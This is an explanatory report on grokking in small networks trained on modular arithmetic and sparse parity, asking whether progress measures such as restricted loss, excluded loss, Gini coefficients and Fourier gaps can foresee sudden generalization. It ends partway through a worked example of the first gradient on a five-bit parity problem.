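# Grokking and hidden progress measures: can sudden generalization be foreseen?

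## Grokking, and what it would take to foresee it

Grokking occurs when a neural network memorizes its training examples, keeps failing on new ones for a long time, and then starts to get them right with no change in the training procedure. Researchers at OpenAI described it in January 2022 after seeing it in very small networks trained on arithmetic. Some researchers treat it as a small-scale version of a larger problem, the abilities that appear unexpectedly in large AI systems, because a small network takes little compute to retrain and can be analyzed piece by piece. The practical question is whether someone who follows a training run closely could know that the jump is coming before the test results show it.

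### Training, memorizing and generalizing

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers divide their examples into training data, which they use to adjust the weights, and test data (some authors write "validation data"), which they hold back to check how well the network handles new inputs. In one training step, the training program runs a batch of training examples through the network, measures the error in the outputs, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Researchers often save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint.

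Accuracy is the share of examples on which the network ranks the right answer highest. Loss is a finer measure of error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over examples. If the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 30% while a wrong answer stays at 35%, the loss on that example falls from 4.6 to 1.2 but the accuracy stays at zero. A jump in accuracy can therefore hide a smooth change in another quantity, which is one reason to think that jumps might be foreseeable.

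A network overfits when it does well on the training data and badly on the test data. The usual response, as Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) explains, is to stop training once the test loss begins to rise. Another is weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so that only weights the data keep pushing up stay large:

new weight = (1 − λ) × old weight − η × gradient

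Here the gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, η is the learning rate (the size of the step) and λ is the strength of the decay. The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures the overall size of the network's weights.

Researchers can sometimes identify a circuit in a trained network, meaning a part that carries out an identifiable computation. A memorizing circuit stores the answers to the training examples, while a generalizing circuit computes the rule behind them and so also works on new inputs. One network can contain both at once, and much of the research on grokking concerns how the balance between them shifts.

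### The 2022 experiments

According to Quanta Magazine, the OpenAI team discovered grokking by accident when a member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run that had long since overfitted. Automatic testing later showed that the network had become accurate on unseen data. The team named the phenomenon after "grok", a word the novelist Robert Heinlein invented for understanding something so completely that one merges with it.

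The report that followed, *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), used tasks that amount to filling in the blanks of a multiplication table. Each example was an equation a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is some operation. Many of the operations were arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock face. Others combined two of the 120 permutations of five objects. The networks received each number or permutation as an arbitrary symbol, with no decimal digits and no hint that 5 comes after 4. They were transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, but with only two layers and about 400,000 weights outside the symbol tables. For each run, the team trained the network on a random fraction of all possible equations and tested it on the rest.

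Their best-known curve comes from division modulo 97 with half of the 9,312 possible equations in the training set. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Test accuracy stayed near chance, about one in 97, until roughly step 100,000, and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Test loss got worse from about step 100 to about step 100,000, which a practitioner would take as a reason to stop training, so it gave no warning of the later improvement.

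Retellings tend to leave out two details about that curve. Power and colleagues plotted steps on a logarithmic axis, which makes the climb look sudden, although going from the first signs of generalization to near-perfect accuracy took most of the million steps. They also ran this example for a million steps without weight decay to emphasize how late generalization can begin, whereas most of their other runs used weight decay and stopped at 100,000 steps.

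The onset of grokking is the step at which test accuracy first crosses a stated threshold, and the delay is the number of steps between fitting the training data and that onset. In the division run, a threshold just above chance puts the onset near 100,000 steps, and a threshold of 99% puts it somewhere near a million, so a claim to have predicted the onset means little unless the threshold is specified.

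The delay depends heavily on how much data the network gets. For products of permutations, with 25% to 30% of the equations in the training set, Power and colleagues found that removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40% to 50%. That compounds to a factor of five to eight over the five points, while the time to fit the training data hardly changed. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise together and there is little or no grokking. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorized the training equations but never generalized within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

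Weight decay had the largest effect of the interventions they tried, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the others. Experiments disagree on whether grokking requires it. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that their networks did not grok modular addition without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights, yet the famous division run had no weight decay. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) reviewed 45 papers in detail and list weight decay, the size of the initial weights and the share of data used for training as the main influences on the delay. They report the same disagreement over whether weight decay is necessary or only helpful.

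### Grokking as a warning about trends

Jacob Steinhardt (2022), a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, included grokking in a much broader argument in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, published the same month as the OpenAI paper. He borrowed from the physicist Philip Anderson the idea that quantitative changes can produce qualitative ones. He called such qualitative changes emergence and used the term phase transition only for the sharp ones.

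His evidence was a short history. In his account, cheap storage made it practical around 1995 to learn from data instead of writing rules by hand. Around 2015, faster hardware and larger datasets let neural networks overtake simpler methods. In 2020, the language model GPT-3 could pick up tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so. His last example was grokking, in which the same network, on the same data, changes qualitatively just by training for longer.

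Most machine-learning researchers forecast by extending measured trends. One of those trends is that qualitative breaks are arriving closer together, so he concluded that extending the trends consistently implies that extrapolation will fail. He therefore advised giving more weight to conceptual reasoning alongside measurement. When a reader objected that the post showed only that such breaks are hard to predict, he answered that he saw strengths and limits in both approaches.

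Steinhardt noted in a footnote that his list probably suffers from selection bias and a tilt towards recent events, but he expected the point to survive a more careful list and offered to bet on it. The caveat matters more for grokking than for the other items. Storage and computing power changed a whole field over decades, and nobody can rerun those changes. Researchers can rerun grokking in one network in an afternoon, and the published examples come from settings they tuned until the effect was dramatic. These examples are good evidence that a network can be changing while its test curve is flat, but weak evidence about how often this happens when nobody is looking for it.

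### Progress measures

If a flat curve can hide progress, we can look for another number that does change. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) defines a progress measure as a single number, computed from the state of training (for instance, the current weights), that predicts the time until the network succeeds. The paper introduced the term while studying networks that learn a hidden rule about strings of bits.

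Nanda and colleagues, including Steinhardt, who suggested the framing, define a progress measure somewhat differently, as one that precedes the jump, has a causal link to it, and varies more smoothly than the test results. The two definitions overlap, but a number can meet either one without meeting the other. It can predict when the jump will happen without helping to cause it, as a barometer predicts rain. It can also be part of the cause and rise smoothly, yet not predict the timing because nobody knows how high it has to get. In this report, a progress measure is a number computed from the state of training that changes steadily before the jump and helps predict it. How much it helps has to be tested in each case.

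Steady change alone does not make a quantity a useful progress measure, since the step counter also changes steadily. If every run of a given kind suddenly generalizes at about the same step, the counter predicts the jump well, but only until someone changes the learning rate.

### Whether, when and what

"Foreseeing" a jump can mean several things, and a method that is good at one may be useless for another.

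Even in toy problems, a jump may never come, as with the operation that never generalized. This is hard to confirm, because a run that has not jumped by step 100,000 might do so at step 300,000. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, distinguishes among runs that only ran out of budget, runs in which the network has settled into the wrong structure, and runs that the experimenter built so that the ability cannot form. An alarm in a run that only ran out of budget may well be correct.

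Predicting when the jump will come is harder, and it is what most people mean by a warning. The prediction has to be a step number or an interval, and it has to vary from run to run if the timing of the jump does.

In modular arithmetic, there is little doubt about what the network will learn, because the experimenter chose the task and holds the test data. Even so, the method it learns can be a surprise. Quanta Magazine reports that a team at MIT trained many networks on modular arithmetic and could identify the algorithm in only about 40% of cases, which fell into two families. Predicting what a general-purpose model will learn is much harder, since tests exist only for abilities that someone has thought of. Steinhardt's later post, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, offers two rules of thumb for what to expect, though not when: an ability that would lower the training loss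 will probably appear eventually, and larger models trained on more data tend to replace simple heuristics with complex ones.

### Four questions for every case

The cases in the following sections differ in task, network and mathematics, so the same four questions go to each.

1. *Did the measure need the answer beforehand?* Some measures require the finished network, or an understanding of the algorithm it will end up with. Others require test data for the ability in question, and a few use only the training loss or the raw weights. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, make a similar distinction and suggest that predictors based on the training loss alone might carry over to larger models. A measure that presupposes the solution can explain a jump beautifully, but it cannot warn of an ability that nobody has yet understood.

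2. *How long was the lead time?* Lead time is the onset step minus the step at which the warning fired. In Howe's scoring a rule may fire only once per run, and a warning after the onset earns nothing. The raw number of steps needs the delay beside it: 10,000 steps is most of a short delay and about a hundredth of the wait in the slowest runs. Howe also insists on reporting lead time together with how well the rule orders the runs from early to late, because a rule can get that order perfectly right simply by detecting each jump as it happens.

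3. *How many false alarms were there?* A false alarm is a warning in a run in which the jump never comes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of such runs that set off the warning. Counting it requires runs that fail, which many studies do not include. Pearce and colleagues supply an example of what can go wrong: a small network, trained without weight decay, developed the tidy periodic structure that usually accompanies the general solution to modular addition, and went from generalizing back to memorizing. Numbers matter here as well. Howe requires at least five failing runs on each side of any split of the data, and even that is a low bar, since five runs without a false alarm are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 45%.

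4. *Did it survive a changed recipe?* The recipe is everything the experimenter sets: the optimizer, learning rate, weight decay, amount of data, network size and starting weights. Pearce and colleagues trained more than a thousand networks on a simple task with strings of 1s and 0s and found that a little weight decay leaves the network memorizing, more produces grokking, more still makes training and test loss fall together, and too much prevents any learning. A threshold that works in the grokking band may mean nothing outside it.

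### Why a curve drawn afterwards is not a forecast

Much of the evidence on hidden progress comes from researchers who train a network until it groks, then go back through the checkpoints and plot some quantity that was already rising while test accuracy was flat. Such a plot is useful, but it isn't a forecast, because researchers make it after they know the network grokked. Retrospective analyses had this limitation before grokking was discovered.

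Ecologists have long looked for early warning signals of sudden collapse, such as wider fluctuations in a fish population. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations under constant conditions, with nothing pushing them towards a tipping point. A few hundred collapsed anyway, by chance. Just before those collapses, they often found the standard warning signs, rising variance and rising autocorrelation (each measurement resembling the one before it more and more). A population that crosses the threshold by chance has to get there by a run of steps in the same direction, so the last stretch of its record looks like a trend. An observer who studied only the populations that collapsed would wrongly conclude that the signals had predicted these chance collapses.

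The prosecutor's fallacy is to conclude that a person who matches the evidence is probably guilty because an innocent person would rarely match it. In a large city, several innocent people may match. The same mistake with grokking is to measure how often a quantity rises before a jump and report that as how often a jump follows when the quantity rises. Suppose a measure gives a warning before every jump and also in 5% of the runs that never jump. If half of all runs jump, about 95% of its warnings are right. If only one run in a hundred jumps, about one warning in six is right. A study in which every network groks cannot detect false warnings in runs that never jump. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the warning signs and never undergo the transition.

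The comparison with ecology is imperfect. Barak and colleagues give good reasons to think that their networks do not find the solution by chance, so a rising curve in a network is more likely to reflect a real process than one in a randomly fluctuating population. But a real process can stall, or can occur in every network, whether or not it generalizes. For example, the weight norm may fall under weight decay even in networks that never generalize.

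Working backwards also lets information from the end of the run leak into the prediction. A researcher can try twenty quantities and publish the one that rose early, or set the alarm threshold after seeing where the jump fell. The leak can also be subtler. Howe once defined the event as the moment a score reached half of that run's own maximum, which nobody can know until the run is over. He dropped the definition after it failed twice in practice. He now recommends fixing every threshold and constant in advance, recording them publicly, and then scoring the rule once on fresh runs. He does not consider an indicator a forecasting tool until it has been tested this way.

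Boettiger and Hastings point out that experiments with replicates avoid the selection problem. Power and colleagues note that their grokking experiments run quickly on a single graphics processor, so anyone can train a hundred networks, including some that fail to generalize, and count the outcomes. Few early studies did this. Nanda and colleagues explained a single jump more fully than anyone before them, but wrote that they had no general criterion for predicting when one would happen.

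## Modular addition: a mechanism read from the weights

Nanda and colleagues started with a network that had already grokked, identified its algorithm from the weights, and then measured how much of that algorithm each earlier checkpoint contained.

### The network and its algorithm

The task was addition modulo 113. The network received two numbers between 0 and 112 as arbitrary symbols, followed by an equals sign, and produced a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that depend only on the differences between logits. The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

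The network was a one-layer transformer. An embedding table turned each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then gathered information from the two input positions, a layer of 512 neurons transformed it, and an output matrix turned the neurons' activity into logits. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and each epoch was a single step on the whole training set. The team set weight decay to 1, which at their learning rate of 0.001 shrank each weight by 0.1% per step. Networks trained this way fitted the training pairs early and reached nearly 100% test accuracy after around 10,000 epochs.

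The trained network represents each number as an angle, as a clock does with hours. For a whole-number frequency k, the number a corresponds to the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the sum wraps around at 113 because a full turn leads back to the start. The computation has four steps.

1. The embedding table supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), the coordinates of the two inputs on a circle.

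2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the coordinates of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. For each candidate answer c, the output matrix computes

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc),

   which equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c.

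4. The output matrix also adds up these scores over several frequencies.

Step 2 is the difficult step for a neural network because matrix multiplication can only form weighted sums of the inputs, and the identities contain products of one input with the other. Attention can form such products because a head multiplies the content of a symbol by an attention weight that also depends on the input. Two of the four heads formed products this way, each at one frequency. The other two mainly amplified the embeddings, perhaps because weight decay had kept them small.

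Addition modulo 7 is small enough to work by hand. For example, 3 + 5 is 8, which wraps around to 1. At the lowest frequency, k = 1, each unit is a turn of 51.4 degrees, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1. The identities give cos(w·8) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62 and sin(w·8) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78, which are the coordinates of 51.4 degrees, the angle of the number 1. Step 3 then gives the correct answer, 1, the highest score, 1.00. Its neighbors 0 and 2 score 0.62, 3 and 6 score −0.22, and 4 and 5 score −0.90.

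With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbors are much closer together. At the lowest frequency, an answer that is off by one scores cos(2π/113), or 0.9985, so the right answer leads by only 0.0015. Using another frequency changes which wrong answers score highest but doesn't widen the gap. At k = 14, for example, the highest-scoring wrong answers are off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one unit short of a full turn.

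Combining frequencies solves the problem, since an answer that nearly matches at one frequency usually misses badly at another. At k = 35, an answer that is off by 8 scores −0.99. The network that the team studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five waves have equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores about 2.6. For the right answer to be a thousand times as likely as its closest rival, their logits must differ by 6.9. One wave would need an amplitude of about 4,500 to produce that gap, whereas five waves need about 3 each. Large amplitudes generally require large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

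### Checking the explanation

Waves in the weights could be a by-product of something else, so the team tested whether the network depended on them. They first applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding table. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real strength, and the later parts of the network used five of those, which the paper calls the key frequencies. A sum of five waves of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), each with a fitted coefficient, explained 95% of the variance in the 1.4 million logits the network produces across all input pairs.

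They then ran ablations, in which researchers delete part of a network, or replace it with what their theory predicts, and measure how much worse the network performs. The test loss before any change was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

- Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially. Deleting everything else lowered it by 70%.
- Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing their activity with that formula raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.
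- The algorithm predicts that the output matrix needs only ten directions in the space of neuron activity, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Keeping only the remaining directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a uniform guess over 113 answers would give.

The idealized version of the network performed better than the real one, so the 5% of variance in the outputs that the formula leaves out does not seem to help performance. A good fit alone would not have shown this, because the formula could still have missed something important. The team found the same pattern in four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

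### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the three phases

Once the team knew the key frequencies, they could separate the generalizing circuit's contribution from everything else at any checkpoint. They used this separation to define two progress measures.

Restricted loss is the loss computed from only the part of the logits that the algorithm would produce. For a given checkpoint, the researchers write the logits as a sum of waves in a and b, keep only the constant and the terms for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the key frequencies, and compute the loss. This measures how well the network would do if nothing interfered with the generalizing circuit.

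To compute excluded loss, the researchers do the reverse, deleting the key frequencies, keeping the rest, and measuring the loss on the training data. Memorized answers should be spread thinly over all frequencies, so deleting five of them should hardly hurt a network that relies on memory, but should badly hurt one that relies on the generalizing circuit for its training answers. Excluded loss therefore tracks how much of the training performance still comes from memorization.

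The two curves and two simpler quantities divide the main run into three phases. The Gini coefficient in the table measures how unevenly the strength of the weights is spread over the frequencies.

| | Memorization (to epoch 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
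| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

The sum of squared weights also falls during circuit formation, and faster during cleanup. So between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the network changes a great deal while its training and test losses hardly move. Its answers on the training data gradually depend less on memory and more on the rule.

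While the generalizing circuit forms, test accuracy stays low because the memorizing circuit is still active. On pairs the network has never seen, the memorizing circuit produces logits unrelated to the right answer, and the waves from the generalizing circuit must outweigh this noise before the network answers correctly. During training, restricting a checkpoint to the five key frequencies raised its accuracy, which shows that the network could already generalize to some extent before it got rid of the interference. Once the generalizing circuit can fit the training data by itself with smaller weights, fitting the data does little to counteract weight decay on the memorizing weights, and they shrink quickly. This argument about weight size led to what researchers now call circuit efficiency, which yields predictions about whether a network will grok at all.

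The gradual movement of both losses is strong evidence, for this task, against an explanation Beren Millidge suggested in 2022. He proposed that training drifts at random among the many solutions that fit the training data until it happens upon one that generalizes. If random drift were the full explanation, nothing inside the network should move steadily towards the generalizing solution beforehand, and no progress measure could exist.

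### The measures as a forecast

The curves in the table begin to move about 8,000 epochs before the test loss drops, which is most of the delay. But they could not have been plotted during the run, because both losses require the key frequencies, which the researchers took from the finished network. Frequencies from one network can't be reused for another, because they differ between runs. Of the four repeat runs, one produced a network with frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, another produced one with 40, 44 and 53, and the other two produced different sets.

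In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues suggest a way around this, which is to compute the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest value. They report that the curves look broadly similar. This version needs neither the finished network nor any test data, so it is the paper's best candidate for a live warning. It still requires knowing that the solution will consist of waves in a + b, and someone had to take apart a trained network to learn that.

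The starting weights may also partly predict the key frequencies. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied modular addition in a different network, with two layers of 100 neurons and no attention. Random starting weights contain every frequency at roughly similar strength, but only three to five survive training. The team kept the starting embeddings fixed, varied the other random choices over many runs, and found a correlation of 0.85 between a frequency's initial strength and how often it survived. When they raised one frequency's initial strength far above the rest, it survived nearly every time, so initial strength affects survival.

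Predicting which frequencies will survive in a single run is harder. Using each frequency's strength and growth at step 4, a simple classifier separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But a modulus of 59 gives 29 frequencies, and if three to five of them survive, always predicting extinction would be right 83% to 90% of the time. Unless the team balanced the two classes, the classifier may add little. It also predicts only which frequencies will survive, not when test accuracy will rise.

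These measures are weakest at predicting when grokking will happen. Restricted loss falls smoothly, but the paper acknowledges that no one knows how low it must get before test accuracy jumps. The curve's only distinctive feature is a bend that appears when grokking is already beginning. The start of circuit formation, when memorization ends, is no better as a warning. All five networks had finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times in different runs, so this warning would come at about the same step every time and could not distinguish an early jump from a late one.

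The false-alarm rate is unknown, although some runs did fail. Networks trained on only 10% or 20% of the pairs had not generalized after 40,000 epochs, and networks trained on addition modulo 53 never generalized at the original weight decay. The published curves cover only one failure, a run without weight decay. Its test accuracy did not jump, and its excluded loss correctly did not rise. Restricted loss in its original form cannot be computed for a failed run, because the key frequencies are taken from the generalizing solution.

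The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, avoids that difficulty. Here it measures how unequally the strength of the embedding table and of the map from neurons to logits is spread over the frequencies. It is near 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and near 1 if a few dominate. Computing it at any checkpoint requires no choice of frequencies and no test data. Like the footnote's version of excluded loss, though, it assumes that frequencies are the right thing to look at.

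The coefficient's drawback is that it gives little advance warning of the jump in generalization. It rises slowly during memorization and circuit formation, and steeply only during cleanup, when the test loss is already falling. If a threshold were set high enough to ignore the early rise, the coefficient would cross it at about the time of the jump.

The threshold would also depend on the training method. Networks trained with weight decay ended with a Gini coefficient between 0.55 and 0.80 for the embedding table. The team also trained networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, in place of weight decay. Some of these grokked too, reaching test accuracies above 99%, but their coefficients ended between 0.19 and 0.26. A threshold based on the weight-decay networks would have missed every jump in the dropout networks.

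Later work mostly still depends on finished networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, finds that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is still retrospective.

### Clocks, pizzas and other solutions

A measure derived from one network works for others only if they learn the same algorithm. Nanda and colleagues trained networks with weight decay and found that all those that generalized used some version of their algorithm, including two-layer networks and networks trained on other moduli. Other researchers soon found more variety in the algorithms that networks learn.

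Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and named the algorithm described above the Clock. When they replaced the attention weights with a constant, so that the attention heads could no longer multiply one input by the other, the networks still solved the task, by a method the authors call the Pizza. It also begins by placing the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them instead of adding their angles. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on a single line through the center, so the network can find the answer by checking which pair of opposite slices a midpoint falls into. The scores differ from those of the Clock by one factor:

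Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, which makes the Pizza unreliable when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other, because the midpoint is then close to the center, where the slices meet. In arithmetic modulo 7, the pairs 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all sum to 1. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for all three pairs, while the Pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. Using several circles at once mostly compensates for this. In one Pizza network, a single circle got 33% of the pairs right and three circles together got 91%. After the researchers isolated each circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, against 75% for the Clock.

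Which algorithm a network learns depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied how much the attention weights could change with the input, from not at all to fully, and found a sharp threshold below which networks learned the Pizza algorithm and above which they learned the Clock. The threshold was higher for wider networks. Both algorithms reach perfect accuracy, so a test curve doesn't show which one a network learned.

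On a Pizza network, restricted loss would still change as the circuit grew, but it would make the algorithm look cleaner than it is. The filter keeps only waves in a + b, which replaces the extra factor's actual value for each pair with its average, about 0.64. The filtered network would then do equally well on every pair, including the nearly opposite ones on which a Pizza circle does badly.

Many networks in the same experiments learned neither algorithm in a recognizable form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy had embeddings that formed circles. The share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two, three or four layers. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves.

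These shares probably overstate the variety. Zhong and colleagues chose the attention dial's setting at random, and in many runs the width too, so most of the networks differed from the standard design. They looked for circles with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and applied a strict cutoff. Ding and colleagues found that this method picks out the circles less cleanly than a Fourier transform does, so some networks that use ordinary waves may have failed the test.

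Weight decay also affects which structure the network learns. Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, trained a tiny network on addition modulo 17, with two numbers to represent each symbol, a hundred times at each of several strengths of weight decay. With the weakest decay no run produced a circle, and with the strongest 18 of the 100 did. The rest mostly formed grids, some of them irregular, and these generalized less well on average. Test curves alone would show that some runs did better than others but not which structure each had learned, and a detector built to find circles would miss the grids.

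### One algorithm behind them all?

Two research teams have argued that the different algorithms share a common plan. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock algorithm to any finite group. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining two of them into a third, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For addition modulo 113, these matrices are rotations, and each frequency corresponds to one representation. In the general algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by how close the product is to the matrix of c.

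Researchers also trained networks on the rearrangements of five objects and redefined restricted and excluded loss using the algorithm these networks learned. Both measures behaved as before, and memorization, circuit formation and cleanup were again visible, though they partly overlapped. This answers the objection that the measures suit only one task. They still cannot predict generalization in advance, because the researchers again had to find out which representations the finished network used, and these varied. Across 50 runs with different random starts, networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and sometimes in what order. In the main run, the network learned a simple representation, which records only whether a rearrangement is odd or even, at around epoch 250 and a more useful one at around epoch 50,000. In a separate run, the network learned two representations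 at different times, which produced two successive jumps, so a warning system that expected a single jump would have been wrong about one of them.

Researchers disagree about how the permutation networks work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, in which neurons respond to cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. Restricted loss is partly protected from such disputes, at least for modular addition, because it depends on the form of the outputs and not on how the neurons produce them.

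McCracken and colleagues then propose a single description that covers the Clock, the Pizza and the cosets, modeled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, many numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. In their account, the network does something similar but looser. A neuron tuned to one frequency responds to a group of answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the network identifies the right answer as the one on which all the frequencies agree. They treat adding angles and averaging points as different ways to implement this same process.

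The proposal makes a prediction that others can check. If a network uses m random frequencies on a task with modulus n, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of the top score, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

The number of frequencies therefore grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For n = 113, four frequencies give an even chance of a lead of one tenth of the top score, and the networks of Nanda and colleagues used three to five. The number of frequencies did grow logarithmically across Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention, on both prime and composite moduli. In one-layer networks, nearly every neuron's input could be described by a single sine wave. This supports the suspicion that many of the unrecognizable solutions are also made of waves.

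The authors acknowledge that they did not test groups between modular addition and the full group of permutations. They also do not know why networks with one hidden layer learn about n/2 frequencies, instead of a handful, when they receive the raw symbols without a trainable embedding table. The more general description is also less useful for foreseeing a jump. An observer could expect a network on this task to end up with a few frequencies whatever its design, but the formula describes finished networks and does not include the training step. Attempts to predict the training step at which the jump occurs have relied on cruder quantities, above all the weight norm.

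## Sparse parity: a measure derived from theory

Nanda and colleagues found their measures by reverse-engineering a trained network, whereas Barak and colleagues started from the mathematics of the task. They chose a problem that theorists already knew to be hard for gradient-based training, worked out the form of the first gradient, and derived a quantity that should grow while the loss is still flat.

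### The task

In the sparse parity problem, the input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product of a fixed set of k of those bits, and the learner has to find out which k. The problem is called parity because the label is −1 when an odd number of those k bits are −1, and sparse because k is much smaller than n. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares it to a light bulb wired to k of n switches, where flipping any one of the k toggles the bulb.

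A partly right guess scores no better than a completely wrong one. Suppose there are 20 bits and the hidden ones are 3, 8 and 14. A learner who guesses 3, 8 and 15 has two of the three right, but the guess gives the correct label only when bits 14 and 15 are equal, which is half the time. A guess of 1, 2 and 5 also scores 50%. Only the exact set scores higher, at 100%. A learner who judges guesses by their accuracy can therefore do no better than try the subsets one after another.

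With 30 bits and four hidden ones, there are 27,405 possible subsets. Each label carries one bit of information, so about 15 examples would in principle be enough to identify the right subset. If the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination also solves the problem quickly. The problem is harder for gradient descent because it works with averages over examples. Theorists have proved that any method limited to noisy averages needs a number of queries that grows roughly as n^k, where n is the number of bits and k is the number of hidden ones.

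### What the networks did

In the main experiments, every training step used a fresh random batch (the online setting). Barak and colleagues tested inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, with two, three or four of them hidden. Their fifteen architecture settings ranged from two-layer networks with 1,000 neurons down to a single neuron with a wave-shaped response. They also varied the batch size from 1 to 1,024, the distribution of the starting weights and the loss function.

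In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the four learning rates tried. This is a lenient criterion. Some settings often failed with small batches, but training was very reliable with large enough ones. Small transformers also learned the task, but needed batches of at least 16 and a different optimizer.

In almost every setting, accuracy stayed at chance for a long stretch and then rose quickly. The number of steps to success grew as a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k. The networks solved problems with fewer hidden bits much sooner, even though they had no built-in preference for rules that use few bits. The power law held only for small problems. The exponent increased at larger n, so extrapolating from the small cases would have predicted the jump too early.

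### Evidence against a lucky search

Millidge suggested that random drift explains grokking. In sparse parity, this would mean that training moves at random until it finds the right subset. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject this explanation.

"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" reports the distribution of success times over a million training runs. Under random search, success is most likely at the first step and less likely at each later one. In the experiment, no run finished much sooner than the typical one, although some took far longer.

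They also trained several runs from the same starting weights on different random data. These runs had similar loss curves and succeeded at similar times, whereas runs with different starting weights varied widely. The starting weights therefore determined much of the timing. In principle, someone could forecast the onset from those weights alone, but the team did not try to build such a predictor.

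Random search should also speed up with more searchers, so a network with a thousand times as many neurons should finish about a thousand times sooner. The team tried widths up to three million neurons, but beyond a certain point extra neurons hardly shortened training time and mainly reduced the number of very slow runs.

Finally, networks still learned the hidden bits after the team flipped 49% of the labels at random. This rules out the schoolbook method, which breaks down when labels contain errors. The result fits a process that averages a weak signal over many examples.

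### The Fourier gap

The weak signal is already present in the first gradient, which can be checked by hand for five bits. Suppose the hidden bits are 1 and 2, and take a single ReLU neuron, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. All five weights start at 1, so the neuron is active on the 16 of the 32 possible inputs that contain more +1s than −1s. The loss is minus the label times the output, so each weight's gradient is minus the average, over all 32 inputs, of the label times that weight's bit, with inactive inputs counting as zero.

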